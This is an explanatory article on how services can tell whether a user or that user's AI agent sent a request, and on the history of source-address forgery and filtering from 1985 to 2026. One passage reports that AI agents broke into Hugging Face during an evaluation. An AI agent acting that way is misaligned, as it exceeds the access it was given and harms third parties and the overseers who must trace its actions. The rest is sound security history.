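# Attributing and Restricting What AI Agents Do with a User's Credentials

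## What a service can tell about who sent a request

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening web pages or calling other programs, toward a goal that a user has set. Many useful goals require logging in, for example to a mailbox, bank account, company database or shop. For these, the agent needs a delegated credential, which is a password, session cookie, key or token that lets it act with some or all of the user's authority. A service, such as a website or programming interface, that receives a request with a valid credential has to decide whether to carry it out, but often cannot tell whether the user or the agent decided to send it.

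Knowing whether a user or their AI agent sent a request matters when a purchase or deletion turns out to be a mistake and someone has to take responsibility for it. It also matters when a service decides which requests to accept, because it may want to admit its customers but block their agents, or give the agents more limited access.

A small purchase shows the difficulty. Alice has an account with an online shop that keeps her card number and home address on file. She tells an agent to reorder printer paper from that account, spending at most $40, and send it to the saved address. The agent finds her usual paper at $32 and places the order.

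### The parts of a request

Placing the order means sending the shop's server a message in HTTP, the protocol of the web. *HTTP Semantics*, the 2022 standard edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, states that a server need not know a client's purpose and can consider each request in isolation. The standard uses "user agent", a term much older than AI agents, for any program that initiates a request, including browsers, billboard screens and light bulbs. The term does not imply that a human is directly using the program when it sends the request.

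The order arrives with four things that might help the shop identify the sender: a source address, a description of the client software, a cookie or token, and the requested action.

The *source address* is the network address to which the reply should go. A sender can forge it, but the reply then goes elsewhere, so a completed web exchange normally shows an address where the other party, or a relay for it, received replies. The address is still weak evidence about a person. A home router puts one public address on the traffic of every device in the house, an office gateway does the same for a whole staff, and anybody can rent an address in another city from a VPN or proxy company. Many large sites also receive requests through a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which adds the visitor's address as a line of text that the site has to trust.

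The *client description* is the User-Agent string, which gives the browser's name and version and usually the operating system. The client software writes this string and can put anything in it. Fielding and colleagues discourage programs from using another product's name, but the only consequence they mention is that the server may treat the name as the user's request for pages tailored to that product. Borrowing names is normal, though. HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, found that the strings from two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, are effectively the same as those from Google's Chrome. Both browsers use Chrome's open-source engine.

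Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, published every header of one request from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, whose browser runs on the company's servers. The User-Agent string was that of Chrome 138 on a Mac, but another header gave the platform as Linux. A third, Sec-Fetch-User, had the value that browsers send when a person's click or keystroke starts a page load, although no person had operated that browser. The request also carried a cryptographic signature in the name of chatgpt.com, which a site could verify. Providers add these signatures voluntarily, and some agents' requests are unsigned.

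The shop relies on the *cookie or token*. When Alice logs in, the shop's server generates a long random value, called a session identifier, which her browser stores as a cookie and returns with each later request. Under *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the browser attaches a cookie only if the cookie's domain and path match those of the request and, for some cookies, the connection is encrypted. Whether a person started the request is not one of the conditions. Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a session identifier, so one login can cover many orders.

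Such a value is hard to forge, because a stranger would have to guess it, but easy to copy. Barth warns that encrypting and signing a cookie's contents does not stop an attacker from moving the cookie to another browser, and Alice can give her agent a cookie in the same way. Programs that bypass web pages usually send a key or token in a separate header. Most of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them.

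The *requested action* is the rest of the message: order one box of this paper, charge the card on file, ship to the saved address. The client writes it, and the shop can check it against stock, price and the state of the account. In one sense nobody can falsify the action, because the shop will do exactly what the message specifies. But the message has no field for the reason behind the action, so the shop never sees Alice's $40 limit, which is in her conversation with the agent.

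### Authentication, authorization and attribution

Authentication means checking who or what holds a credential. The shop's server looks up the session identifier, finds a live session that began with Alice's password, and treats the request as hers. Authorization means deciding what the holder may do. Alice's account may order goods and charge her card but may not change the shop's prices. HTTP has a separate error code for each, so a server should answer 401 when credentials are missing or invalid and 403 when they are valid but inadequate for the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to agents, since knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action for a given person or task.

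Attribution means establishing which person, which agent and which instruction an action came from. Alice's order can pass both of the other checks and still leave this unknown. The order may have come from Alice, her agent, her son at the same laptop, or a thief with a copy of her cookie. If the agent had misread her instruction and ordered $400 worth of paper, the order would still have passed both checks, because the account may spend $400 and nobody has told the shop about the limit.

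The shop's log might contain this line:

```
14:02:11  account=alice  address=203.0.113.24  client="Chrome 142, macOS"
          POST /orders  item=printer-paper  total=$32.00  ship-to=saved  accepted
```

The order log entry is the same whether Alice or the agent pressed the button in her browser. Scripts on the checkout page could have recorded typing and mouse movement, which differ between people and agents, but an ordinary order log doesn't include them.

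Companies have the same problem in their internal systems. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) write that when an agent uses a person's credential, its actions are indistinguishable from that person's "in every downstream log". "Every" may be too strong, since they give no measurements and both work for a company that builds controls for agents. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, South (2025) makes the more defensible claim that the actions are "often" indistinguishable.

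*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists what a service would need to verify: that the sender is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the necessary permissions for the action. The log line above covers perhaps half of the second item, because it contains a user's name but no information about an agent.

The missing evidence usually exists somewhere. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, study a harder case than Alice's, in which the service does not know whose agent it is dealing with. The service has a record of the harmful actions and the network traffic, and the company that hosts the model has logs that tie each model call to a customer account, but neither can match its records to the other's. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.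 Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues concede that services have the same difficulty identifying human intruders.

The shop Alice uses is better placed, because it can trace the credential to a customer it already knows. But it doesn't know which agent sent the request or what instruction the agent was given. Those records are with the agent's provider and in Alice's chat history.

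### Three ways an agent holds a user's authority

How much the shop can learn depends on how Alice handed over her authority and on whose machine the agent runs.

An agent can control a browser in which Alice has already logged in. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes how the model receives the page as code, a screenshot or both, and responds with a tool call, such as a click or typing. An automation interface then carries out the call in a real browser. The model never needs to see Alice's cookie, because the browser attaches it to requests just as it would for Alice.

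Alice can instead give the agent her password, or a key that the shop issues for use by programs. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe sharing personal and company credentials with agents as a common pattern. With the password, the agent can do nearly everything Alice can, quite possibly including changing the password. A key may not limit the agent any further. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that such keys give broad access, provide no proof of the caller's identity, and often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a replacement for these credentials, describes them as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", meaning that they apply to whatever the agent happens to do, anyone can copy them to another machine, they give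 more access than the task needs, and they work for whoever has them.

The remaining possibility is a limited token. Alice approves the agent's access on the shop's own page, and the shop gives the agent's software a token for certain operations, such as reading past orders and placing new ones. The agent never has the password, and the shop can record an identifier for the client software next to Alice's name. That identifier may be of little use, because South describes how the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets any program register itself and obtain one, with no link to a real developer or company. The shop also needs an interface that accepts tokens. If it offers only web pages, the agent has to use the browser or the password.

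| How the agent holds authority | What the shop sees if the agent runs on Alice's device | What the shop sees if it runs on a provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Drives a logged-in browser | Alice's existing session, her home address, her usual browser string | A separate session that Alice opened in the remote browser, a data-centre address, sometimes a provider's signature |
| Stores her password | A new login with the right password, from her home address | A new login with the right password, from an unfamiliar address |
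| Stores her key | A valid key for her account, from her home address | The same key, from a data-centre address |
| Holds a limited token | Her account and an identifier for the client software, from her home address | The same account and identifier, from a data-centre address |

Agents that use a local browser are the hardest for the shop to identify. Wang and colleagues note that many agents use browsers with generic User-Agent strings and that some run on home networks, where neither the IP address nor the User-Agent string distinguishes them from people. South calls it "nearly impossible" to distinguish the actions of an agent that works through the screen from those of its user.

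When an agent runs on a provider's servers, the shop can see that its requests come from a data-centre address, which suggests an agent but could also mean a customer is using a VPN. A correct password entered from an unfamiliar place also looks like password theft, so a shop that blocks such logins will turn away some of its customers' agents, whatever they were sent to do.

A local agent can also fit more than one row of the table. Fisher and Galluzzo describe the common practice of running an agent under the user's own computer account, which gives it broad access to whatever that account can reach. An agent with a limited token for the shop may then also be able to reach Alice's saved passwords or her open browser session.

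South distinguishes *impersonation*, in which the service sees only the user, from *delegation*, in which the credential names both the user and the agent. Driving the browser and storing the password are both impersonation. A token can support delegation only if its issuer includes the agent's identity in it.

NIST is considering how a service could tell the two identities apart, so far only for agents inside organisations. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project on how access systems could distinguish agents from humans and link an agent's actions to both the agent and a specific user. The first stage would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which is roughly what Alice's agent is to the shop. In November 2026, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software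 and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the page's term for AI), still listed the project's status as soliciting comments.

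## Forged source addresses and the first filters, 1985 to 2000

On the Unix networks of the 1980s, a source address could take the place of a password. Berkeley's version of Unix, 4.2BSD, included rlogin, a command for logging in to one computer from another. The Unix Programmer's Manual page *rlogin(1C)* (1985) describes a file on each machine, /etc/hosts.equiv, that listed other machines sharing its account names. Users with the same account name on both machines could log in from a listed machine without a password. Users could also keep private lists of other machines and account names that could log in to their accounts.

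When a connection arrived, the receiving computer checked only that its source address was on the list. The connecting machine supplied the user's name, and the receiving computer relied on that machine to have checked who the user was. This was convenient and kept passwords off the network, where an eavesdropper could have read them. But Kantor (1991) warned in *BSD Rlogin* that an intruder who compromised one machine could get into every other machine that trusted it.

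An intruder who could forge a listed machine's address did not have to break into the machine. Morris (1985) pointed out in *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* that the sending computer fills in the source address, and that neither Berkeley's software nor the internet's protocols could discover a packet's true origin. Sending packets with a false source address is called spoofing. To complete a connection, each side must acknowledge a number that the other has just sent, and replies to spoofed packets go to the forged address rather than to the impostor. But Berkeley's software chose numbers that an outsider could predict, so an impostor could acknowledge them without seeing the replies.

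Steven Bellovin, who like Morris worked at Bell Labs, found that a colleague's new workstation had accidentally taken the network gateway's address, and he worried that somebody could do the same on purpose. In his 1989 paper on weaknesses in the internet's protocols, he attributed several of them to the use of addresses for authentication. About fifteen years later, he added in *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* that only Berkeley's software used addresses this way and that no official standard had endorsed it.

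Intruders were forging source addresses by January 1995, when the CERT Coordination Center, a group that responds to internet security incidents, issued a warning. CERT's *IP Spoofing Attacks and Hijacked Terminal Connections* (1995) recommended two filters on the router between a site and the internet. One blocks incoming packets whose source address belongs inside the site, so that outsiders cannot pose as trusted machines. The other blocks outgoing packets whose source address belongs elsewhere, which protects other sites but not the one that installs it. That June, CERT (1995) counted 170 reported spoofing attacks over a few weeks and described them as largely successful.

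### The SYN floods of 1996

A site could protect its logins from forged addresses by requiring passwords again. But a server still had to send its replies to the source address, and attackers exploited this in 1996.

On September 6, 1996, somebody began flooding the mail servers of Panix, the first company to sell internet connections in New York City. Panix's 6,000 customers could not receive email, according to Time's *PANIX ATTACK*. Two hacker magazines, *2600* and *Phrack*, had recently published code for such attacks. Panix's co-owner, Rosen, wrote in *Understanding and Defending Against SYN Attacks* that the attacker had modified the method to make it harder to resist.

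The attack exploits the way in which two computers open a connection under TCP, the protocol that then carried web pages, email and remote logins alike. CERT's *TCP SYN Flooding and IP Spoofing Attacks* (1996) describes the exchange, known as the three-way handshake:

1. The client sends a SYN ("synchronize") packet asking for a connection.
2. The server records the request in a table of half-open connections and sends a SYN-ACK packet to the source address.
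3. The client answers with an ACK ("acknowledge") packet, and the connection is open.

The network engineer Wesley Eddy explains that the third packet verifies that the client can receive packets at the address it gave. Until that packet arrives, the server must keep an entry in the table for an unverified client. If the source address is forged and no computer answers there, the third packet never arrives, and the server keeps the entry until a timer runs out. When the table is full, the server cannot accept new connections.

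An attacker needed very little traffic to fill the table. In *New Denial of Service Attack on Panix*, a September 1996 thread on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, Villamizar (1996) gave the example of a server with room for eight half-open connections and a timer of 75 seconds. Eight packets every 75 seconds, or about one every nine seconds, would keep that table full. According to Panix's notice to its users, which Frissell (1996) passed on in *PANIX.COM down*, the flood was 150 packets a second, or 50 for each machine under attack. Fifty packets a second is over 400 times the rate needed to keep the table in Villamizar's example full.

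The forged addresses had to be unresponsive, because a working computer that receives a SYN-ACK it never asked for normally sends back a reset, and the server then deletes the entry. Bass (1996) reported in the same thread that a test flood had no effect on a server when it used reachable source addresses, but a "severe and immediate" effect when it used spoofed ones.

Panix could not block the sender because its attacker put a different random address on each packet. The company's routers had no pattern to match, and a forged request looked the same as a real customer's. Panix could have blocked the packets if they had all carried one organization's addresses, but that might have been worse. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 1998) describes a flood that appears to come from an uninvolved, legitimate network. If the forged packets carry a university's addresses, for instance,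 the victim's administrator may block the whole university. The administrator then unwittingly helps the attacker by denying the university's students and staff access to the server. The university's computers may also receive a stream of unrequested SYN-ACK packets.

The Berkeley list of trusted machines and the block on the university are both source-based controls, which allow or refuse a request based on where it comes from or what client sent it, not on what it asks for. A forged address can defeat either kind of rule by getting an intruder in or by shutting legitimate users out.

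The Associated Press reported in *Hacker Exposes Weakness of Net Construction* that Panix had been unable to connect its customers to the internet for nearly a week. Freedman, who had been campaigning for filters with Rosen, replied in *SYN Flooding Attack resulting in "Denial of ISP Service"* (1996) that Panix "was NOT shut down". Freedman's account fits CERT's description of the attack, which usually blocks new incoming connections but not existing or outgoing ones. Incoming connections still mattered a great deal to Panix because it earned a considerable part of its income from hosting websites.

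Panix got relief by changing its own servers. By September 17, Metzger (1996) had reported in the thread that the company had hardened its operating systems and that the attacks had subsided, possibly because they no longer worked well. Villamizar estimated that a corrected system could withstand floods of up to roughly 1,000 packets a second. Such repairs help a server survive forged packets, but they do not stop anyone from sending them or show where they came from.

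### A check near the sender

Rosen and others wanted internet providers to stop forged packets at the source. Apart from that idea, Rosen (1996) wrote in *SYN floods continue*, "I have yet to hear *anyone* come up with any ideas even remotely reasonable" for the long term. Ferguson and Senie set the idea out in January 1998 in RFC 2267, part of the Requests for Comments series in which the internet's engineers publish standards and advice. A revised version, RFC 2827, replaced it in May 2000.

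The method is called ingress filtering, because a provider applies it where a customer's packets enter the provider's network. It was the original form of source address validation, the general name for dropping packets whose source address could not properly have come from where they entered. The provider already knows which addresses its customer may use. In the example from Ferguson and Senie (2000), the customer has the block 204.69.207.0/24, and the filter on the router that serves it follows this rule:

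```
IF    packet's source address is within 204.69.207.0/24
THEN  forward it

IF    packet's source address is anything else
THEN  drop it
```

An internet address of this kind has 32 bits, which people write as four numbers from 0 to 255. The "/24" means the first 24 bits, or the first three numbers, are fixed. The last 8 bits are free, so the block contains 2⁸ = 256 addresses, from 204.69.207.0 to 204.69.207.255.

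Suppose a computer in the block sends a packet with the source address 204.69.207.17. The router forwards it because the first three numbers match the block's. The same computer then sends a SYN with the source address 192.168.0.4, one of the forged addresses in Ferguson and Senie's account of the floods. The router drops this packet, so the server doesn't reserve a place for it. Ferguson and Senie advise administrators to log dropped packets because they may reveal suspicious activity.

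The rule would have drastically reduced a flood like the one against Panix. An address chosen at random from all 2³² possibilities has a 2⁸/2³² chance, or about one in 16.8 million, of falling inside this block. If the whole flood had come from behind such a filter, its 150 packets a second would have shrunk to about one packet every 31 hours. An attacker could respond by using only addresses in the block, but the victim could then refuse traffic from those 256 addresses until somebody dealt with the attacker.

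The size of the block therefore matters. The 1998 version used 9.0.0.0/8 as its example, which leaves a sender about 16.8 million addresses to choose from. Ferguson and Senie also suggested a much tighter check for people who dialed in from a single computer. The provider had assigned that computer one address, so the provider's equipment could reject packets with any other source address.

The filter has to be near the sender because the information it needs exists only there. Routers forward packets by destination address and normally do not need to examine the source. In Ferguson and Senie's diagram, the attacker's provider, D, passes traffic to a larger provider, C, which also serves a separate network with the block 11.0.0.0/8. C passes the traffic of both to a third provider, B. If the attacker forges the address 11.0.0.5, the router between D and the attacker can detect the forgery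 because nobody on that link has that address. B cannot detect it, because the packet arrives on the same link as real packets from 11.0.0.0/8 and looks just like them. B could still discard packets with a source address such as 192.168.0.4, which is reserved for private networks and should never appear on the open internet.

Ferguson and Senie considered a more automatic test, in which a router looks up the route back to a packet's source address and drops the packet if that route uses a different link from the one the packet arrived on. They rejected the test because internet traffic often travels out by one path and back by another, so the router would have dropped legitimate packets.

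Some engineers doubted that providers would ever install enough filters. Vixie (1996) agreed in the Panix thread that the check belonged at the sending end, but called it impractical because there were too many sending networks, few people knew how to set up the filters, and only complete coverage would stop the attacks. In 2000 the internet's standards leadership approved the filtering document as a Best Current Practice, up from the 1998 version's information-only status. The announcement, the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2000), described the filtering as already in use and generally considered good practice. The new status was still only a recommendation, and a provider that followed it mainly protected people outside its own network. CERT had told providers in 1996 that the filters would not directly protect their own customers from attack.

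### What the filter could not do, and what it did for tracing

Ferguson and Senie wrote that their method does "absolutely nothing" against floods from valid addresses. If the attacker at 204.69.207.17 sends a million packets under that address, the filter forwards them all, because it limits neither the number of packets a computer sends nor their contents.

The filter also does not stop a sender from forging a neighbor's address. The computer at 204.69.207.17 can send packets as 204.69.207.80, and the router will forward them because both addresses are in the permitted block. If the computer at 204.69.207.80 is switched off, it will not send the resets that would reveal the forgery, so even a SYN flood remains possible.

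The filter could also drop legitimate traffic. Under Mobile IP, a scheme for computers that move between networks, a visiting laptop still sent packets from its home address. A filter on the visited network could not distinguish these packets from spoofed ones. The remedy was to send them through the laptop's home network first.

The filter could greatly improve on the 1996 methods of tracing attackers. When a source address is false, each carrier along the path has to find where the packets enter its network and then ask the next carrier to do the same. Three days into the Panix attack, Freedman (1996) reported in *SYN floods* that one carrier, MCI, was very cooperative, while Sprint said it had no time to help, even though Panix was its customer. Rosen (1996), in *SYN attack makes NandO Times as well*, quoted a later message from Freedman saying that Sprint had since agreed to help, but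 that by then the attacks were too short to trace.

Ferguson and Senie claimed at the start of their document that filtering would let a victim easily trace an attacker to the "true source". Later in the document, they claimed only that an administrator could be sure the attack came from within the known block of addresses. The rule supports only this narrower claim, since a sender can still forge another address in that block. Someone at that network has to work out which machine sent the packets and who was using it.

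The filter at 204.69.207.0/24 stops its users from forging outside addresses, but it cannot stop an attacker on an unfiltered network from forging 204.69.207.17. A victim who sees that address can be confident of its origin only if the networks from which it could have been forged also have filters. A provider that filters all its own customers can still show that packets bearing other networks' addresses did not come from them, which removes one network from the search.

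## How far address filtering spread, and what it cannot stop, 2000 to 2026

Ferguson and Senie's filter works if a provider knows every source address its customer may properly use. For a customer with one provider and one block of addresses, the filter takes a few lines of configuration. But many companies, universities and smaller providers are multihomed, meaning they buy connections from two or more providers so that they can stay online when one fails or use whichever is faster. A multihomed network may send packets through one provider and receive the replies through another. If a provider knows only some of the network's addresses, its filter will drop some legitimate traffic.

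*Ingress Filtering for Multihomed Networks* (Baker and Savola, 2004), also known as RFC 3704, described the ways a provider could build its filter in that case. A provider can keep a list of each customer's addresses by hand, as in the original design, but when a customer gains a block, the router discards packets from the new addresses until somebody updates the list. Alternatively, the router can build the list from its routing information. Networks use a protocol called BGP to announce to their neighbors which address blocks they can reach. Each network that takes part under its own number is an *autonomous system*, or AS, and researchers who count "networks" usually mean these.

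### A company with two providers

Suppose a company has two address blocks, 192.0.2.0/24 and 198.51.100.0/24, and two providers, North and South. It announces the first block only to North and the second only to South. South then announces the second block to North over a direct link between them. The company sends North a packet with the source address 198.51.100.7, which is genuine because it belongs to the company. *Enhanced Feasible-Path Unicast Reverse Path Forwarding* (RFC 8704; Sriram, Montgomery and Haas, 2020) uses a case like this to compare the automatic checks.

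Under the *strict* check, the router accepts a packet only if it would send a reply to the source address over the link on which the packet arrived. North would reply through South, so it drops the company's packet. Ferguson and Senie had rejected this test because it drops such packets. Baker and Savola still considered it a simple, cheap and fast filter at the edge of the internet, where traffic usually goes out and back over the same link.

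The *feasible-path* check accepts a packet if any route the router has received for the source address, even a second-best one, uses the link the packet arrived on. The check still rejects the packet here, because North has received a route to the second block only from South. The packet would pass if the company announced both blocks to both providers and marked some of the routes as backups.

Under the *loose* check, the router accepts a packet if it has a route to the source address over any link. North accepts the company's packet, but it would also accept one with the address of almost any machine on the internet. Baker and Savola judged the loose check useless as an ingress filter in most cases. Some versions of the check stop nothing if the router has a default route, a catch-all for addresses that have no specific route.

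The *enhanced* check in RFC 8704 groups address blocks by the AS that first announced them. North received the announcement for the first block over the company's link and the one for the second from South, and both list the company as the origin. North therefore accepts packets from either block on the company's link.

This version of the enhanced check, Algorithm A, works only if the router receives an announcement for at least one of the company's blocks on each link. It fails if, for example, the company reaches North through two smaller providers and has told one of them not to pass its announcements on. Algorithm B solves this by combining the blocks of all North's customers into one list and using it on every customer link, but this lets one customer forge another's address.

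| Packet arriving at North on the company's link | Strict | Feasible-path | Loose | Enhanced (A) | Enhanced (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from the company's second block | dropped | dropped | passes | passes | passes |
| Forged, with the address of another customer of North | dropped | dropped | passes | dropped | passes |
| Forged, with the address of an unrelated network elsewhere | dropped | dropped | passes | dropped | dropped |
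| Forged, with a private address such as 192.168.0.4 | dropped | dropped | dropped, if there is no default route | dropped | dropped |
| Forged, with the address of another computer in the company's first block | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Sriram and colleagues recommend the strict check for a customer network that has a single provider and no customers of its own, and Algorithm B for more complicated customer networks. On links to other large networks, where traffic from thousands of sources is mixed together, they recommend only the loose check. A forged packet that gets past the first provider is therefore unlikely to face a stricter check later.

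They also write that providers often worry about dropping their customers' legitimate packets. The worry is reasonable, because customers will complain if their packets disappear, while the provider is unlikely to notice a forged packet that gets through.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the RFCs, has a working group called SAVNET that is looking for better ways to validate source addresses. The IETF's list of the group's documents, *Source Address Validation in Intra-domain and Inter-domain Networks (savnet)*, shows that SAVNET had published one RFC by late November 2026. That document, RFC 10078 from October 2026, describes the problem of validating addresses inside a single network and sets requirements for a solution. The matching document for traffic between networks was in its 23rd revision and under review by the IETF's leadership. The group's two architecture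 documents were still drafts, so SAVNET had not yet published a standard that an operator could install.

### The provider pays and other networks benefit

Better checks would reduce the risk to a provider's own customers, but they would give the provider little reason to filter. Outbound filtering mainly protects the targets of *reflection* attacks, in which someone sends a small query to a public server under the victim's address and the server sends its much larger answer to the victim. The server is often a DNS resolver, which looks up the network address behind a website's name. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) notes that the operator bears the cost of filtering while the rest of the internet gets the benefits.

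Network operators give similar reasons for missing filters. In a 2017 survey of 84 operators, summarized in *Source Address Validation* (Korczyński and Nosyk, 2023), they cited the risk of dropping legitimate traffic, the limits of their equipment and the lack of a direct economic benefit.

*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) describes a project to persuade network operators to block forged packets. Between February 2016 and December 2018, the project sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had let such packets out. In April 2018 it also began naming these networks on the public mailing lists that operators read. The rate of repairs did not fall when the private emails stopped, and the paper concludes that they had no measurable effect. This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would give, because the public reports had already begun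 and may have prompted repairs that the emails would otherwise have prompted. Either way, the project achieved repairs in only 352 blocks of 256 addresses each, and found roughly ten times as many blocks that still let forged packets out.

Since 2014, operators have been able to join a voluntary initiative called MANRS, whose commitments include source address validation. In Luckie and colleagues' data, MANRS members were no more likely to filter than other operators.

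Luckie and colleagues also considered regulation, and Korczyński and Nosyk mention legal liability for attacks that start in an operator's network as one of the scenarios they discussed. Luckie and colleagues concluded that only equipment makers were likely to reach the remaining networks, by selling routers with the filter on by default. Operators would then not each have to act against their own interest, although those with multihomed customers would still have to choose the right check or switch the filter off.

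CAIDA, an internet research group at the University of California, San Diego, still publishes reports on networks that let forged packets out. *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) names 26 networks in the United States and Canada that did so that month. CAIDA first detected forged packets from one of them, the large carrier Level 3, in March 2016. The report also lists six networks that appear to have fixed the problem. ColoCrossing is on both lists, with a repair dated March 19 and another forged packet on March 20.

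### How many networks filter

Testing whether a network lets forged packets out requires someone to send one from inside it. Since 2005, CAIDA's Spoofer project has therefore relied on volunteers who install a program that sends forged packets to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, nothing on the way has filtered them.

Beverly, Koga and claffy (2013), in *Initial Longitudinal Analysis of IP Source Spoofing Capability on the Internet*, estimated from these tests that about 25% of networks permitted spoofing. Of the 1,586 networks tested over the previous year, 390 (24.6%) let forged packets out from every part tested, 61.5% blocked them, and 13.9% gave mixed results. They saw no clear trend in either direction since 2005.

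In mid-November 2026, CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* page gave results for 777 networks that volunteers had tested over IPv4 in the past year, with no home router or similar device rewriting the addresses on the way. Of these, 575 (74%) blocked packets with forged source addresses, 143 (18%) let them out from every part tested, and 59 (8%) had mixed results.

The improvement in these figures since 2013 does not show that filtering has spread, because different volunteers tested different networks and CAIDA has changed how it groups addresses. In 2019, with far more tests than in 2013, Luckie and colleagues found no measurable increase in filtering over the preceding decade. The figures also probably overstate how well the internet is protected. The volunteers are unusual in being willing to give a stranger's program administrator rights on their computers, and operators who have never heard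 of the problem are less likely to have such a volunteer on their network.

*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different figure. It combined several methods in January 2026 and found no outbound filtering in 85.8% of the 2,648 networks it could test with 32-bit addresses. Some of its methods use faulty devices that forward a query without replacing its source address, and so send forged packets by accident. A forged packet that gets out shows that the network does not filter, but if none gets out, the network may filter or may contain no faulty device. Because the basic version of this method can identify only networks that do not filter, the 85.8% is a poor estimate for the whole internet. CAIDA's figures are the better guide, even though they rely on volunteers.

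Wang, Li and colleagues also measured how finely the outbound filters distinguished between addresses. About two-thirds worked on blocks of 256 to 65,536 addresses, so a sender could still impersonate many other addresses in the same block.

Filtering in the other direction is easier to measure. This is the inbound filter that CERT had recommended in 1995 against outsiders posing as inside machines. Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!*, tested for it across the whole internet in December 2019:

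1. They sent a DNS query to every address in the public routing table, forging the next address up as the source. The query to 1.2.3.5, for instance, appeared to come from 1.2.3.6.
2. If the network had no inbound filter and the target was a DNS resolver, the resolver saw a query from a neighbor and tried to answer it.
3. To find the answer, the resolver had to contact a server that the researchers controlled, which recorded the visit.

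The test found 32,673 vulnerable networks, or 49% of all those in the routing table. But a large network counts as vulnerable even if only a small part of it is unfiltered. The vulnerable share was 24% of announced address blocks and 9% of groups of 256 addresses. The method also misses any network without a resolver that responds, so the real shares may be higher. In 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues used more methods and found no inbound filtering in 66.6% of the networks they tested.

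An inbound filter protects the network that installs it, so reluctance to pay for other networks' protection cannot explain why so many networks lack one. Korczyński and Nosyk suggest that operators overlooked inbound filtering because reflection attacks had drawn their attention to outbound filtering.

In *Martians Among Us*, Anghel, Lone and colleagues (2025) looked for packets with private or reserved source addresses, which no network should pass to another. They used records of traceroute, a tool that sends packets designed to expire at each router along a path. Each router returns an error message with its own address as the source. If that address is private, such as 10.0.0.1, every network that carried the message back failed to drop it. In one day's records from each month between 2017 and 2023, they found 14,463 networks that had carried such packets.

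That number is not a count of networks where an attacker could forge any address. The packets came mostly from routers with private addresses and were not deliberate forgeries, and the error messages may have returned by a different path from the recorded one. Only 269 networks appeared in all 84 months. CAIDA's volunteers had tested some of the same networks, and 63% of those had blocked forged packets. An operator can evidently stop its customers from forging addresses and still pass on packets with obviously wrong source addresses.

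### Attacks that need no forgery

Universal filtering would still be worthwhile. Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 attacks above one terabit per second in the first half of 2026, and reported that reflection had overtaken floods from hijacked devices as the largest share. Reflection depends on forged addresses, and if every network filtered these from its outbound traffic, attackers could aim reflection only at their own neighbors.

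An attacker who controls a large enough botnet, a network of hijacked devices, can flood a victim from the devices' real addresses. In late 2025, a botnet called Aisuru/Kimwolf sent 31.4 terabits per second at targets behind Cloudflare in a 35-second attack, the largest publicly disclosed at the time. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) puts the botnet at more than two million Android devices, most of them off-brand televisions.

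Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* describes the flood as part of a campaign that also included over 200 million web requests per second. Web requests require a completed handshake, so at least those came from real source addresses, and an ingress filter would have forwarded them all.

Each device needs to send little traffic. Microsoft traced an earlier attack by the same botnet, of 15.72 terabits per second, to 500,000 addresses. Each address sent an average of about 31 megabits per second, which many home connections can supply. By early 2026 the security company Qrator was tracking a botnet of 13.5 million devices, ten times its size a year before, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*.

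A *residential proxy* passes a paying customer's request to a website through a device in somebody's house. The website sees the home's address, which a filter accepts as genuine because the packet did leave that house. Some people agree to share their connection this way, but others don't know they are doing it. The Hacker News reports that IPIDEA, a Beijing-based proxy company, enrolled devices through at least 600 Android apps with hidden proxy software and more than 3,000 Windows programs posing as ordinary updates. IPIDEA sold access under at least a dozen brands. Google disrupted the network in January 2026, but by then the operators of Aisuru/Kimwolf had already used such proxies to reach and infect more devices.

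Shared addresses cause a similar problem without any wrongdoing. There are too few 32-bit addresses for every device, so many internet providers put a large number of customers behind one public address. This is *carrier-grade NAT*, a larger version of what a home router does for a household. Anghel and colleagues describe a block of about four million addresses, 100.64.0.0/10, that the internet's authorities have set aside for use inside such systems. To find out which customer sent a request, a website has to ask the provider, which can answer only if it recorded which customer was using which connection at that moment.

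### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist admits requests from listed addresses, and a blocklist refuses them. Forged addresses still defeat both.

Many DNS resolvers use an allowlist that covers only their own network, to stop outsiders from using them in attacks. *The Closed Resolver Project* (Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues, 2020) used the neighbor test described above to get past 4.25 million of these lists. Morris described the same weakness in 1985, but here the impostor does not have to guess an acknowledgment number, because a DNS query usually fits in a single packet.

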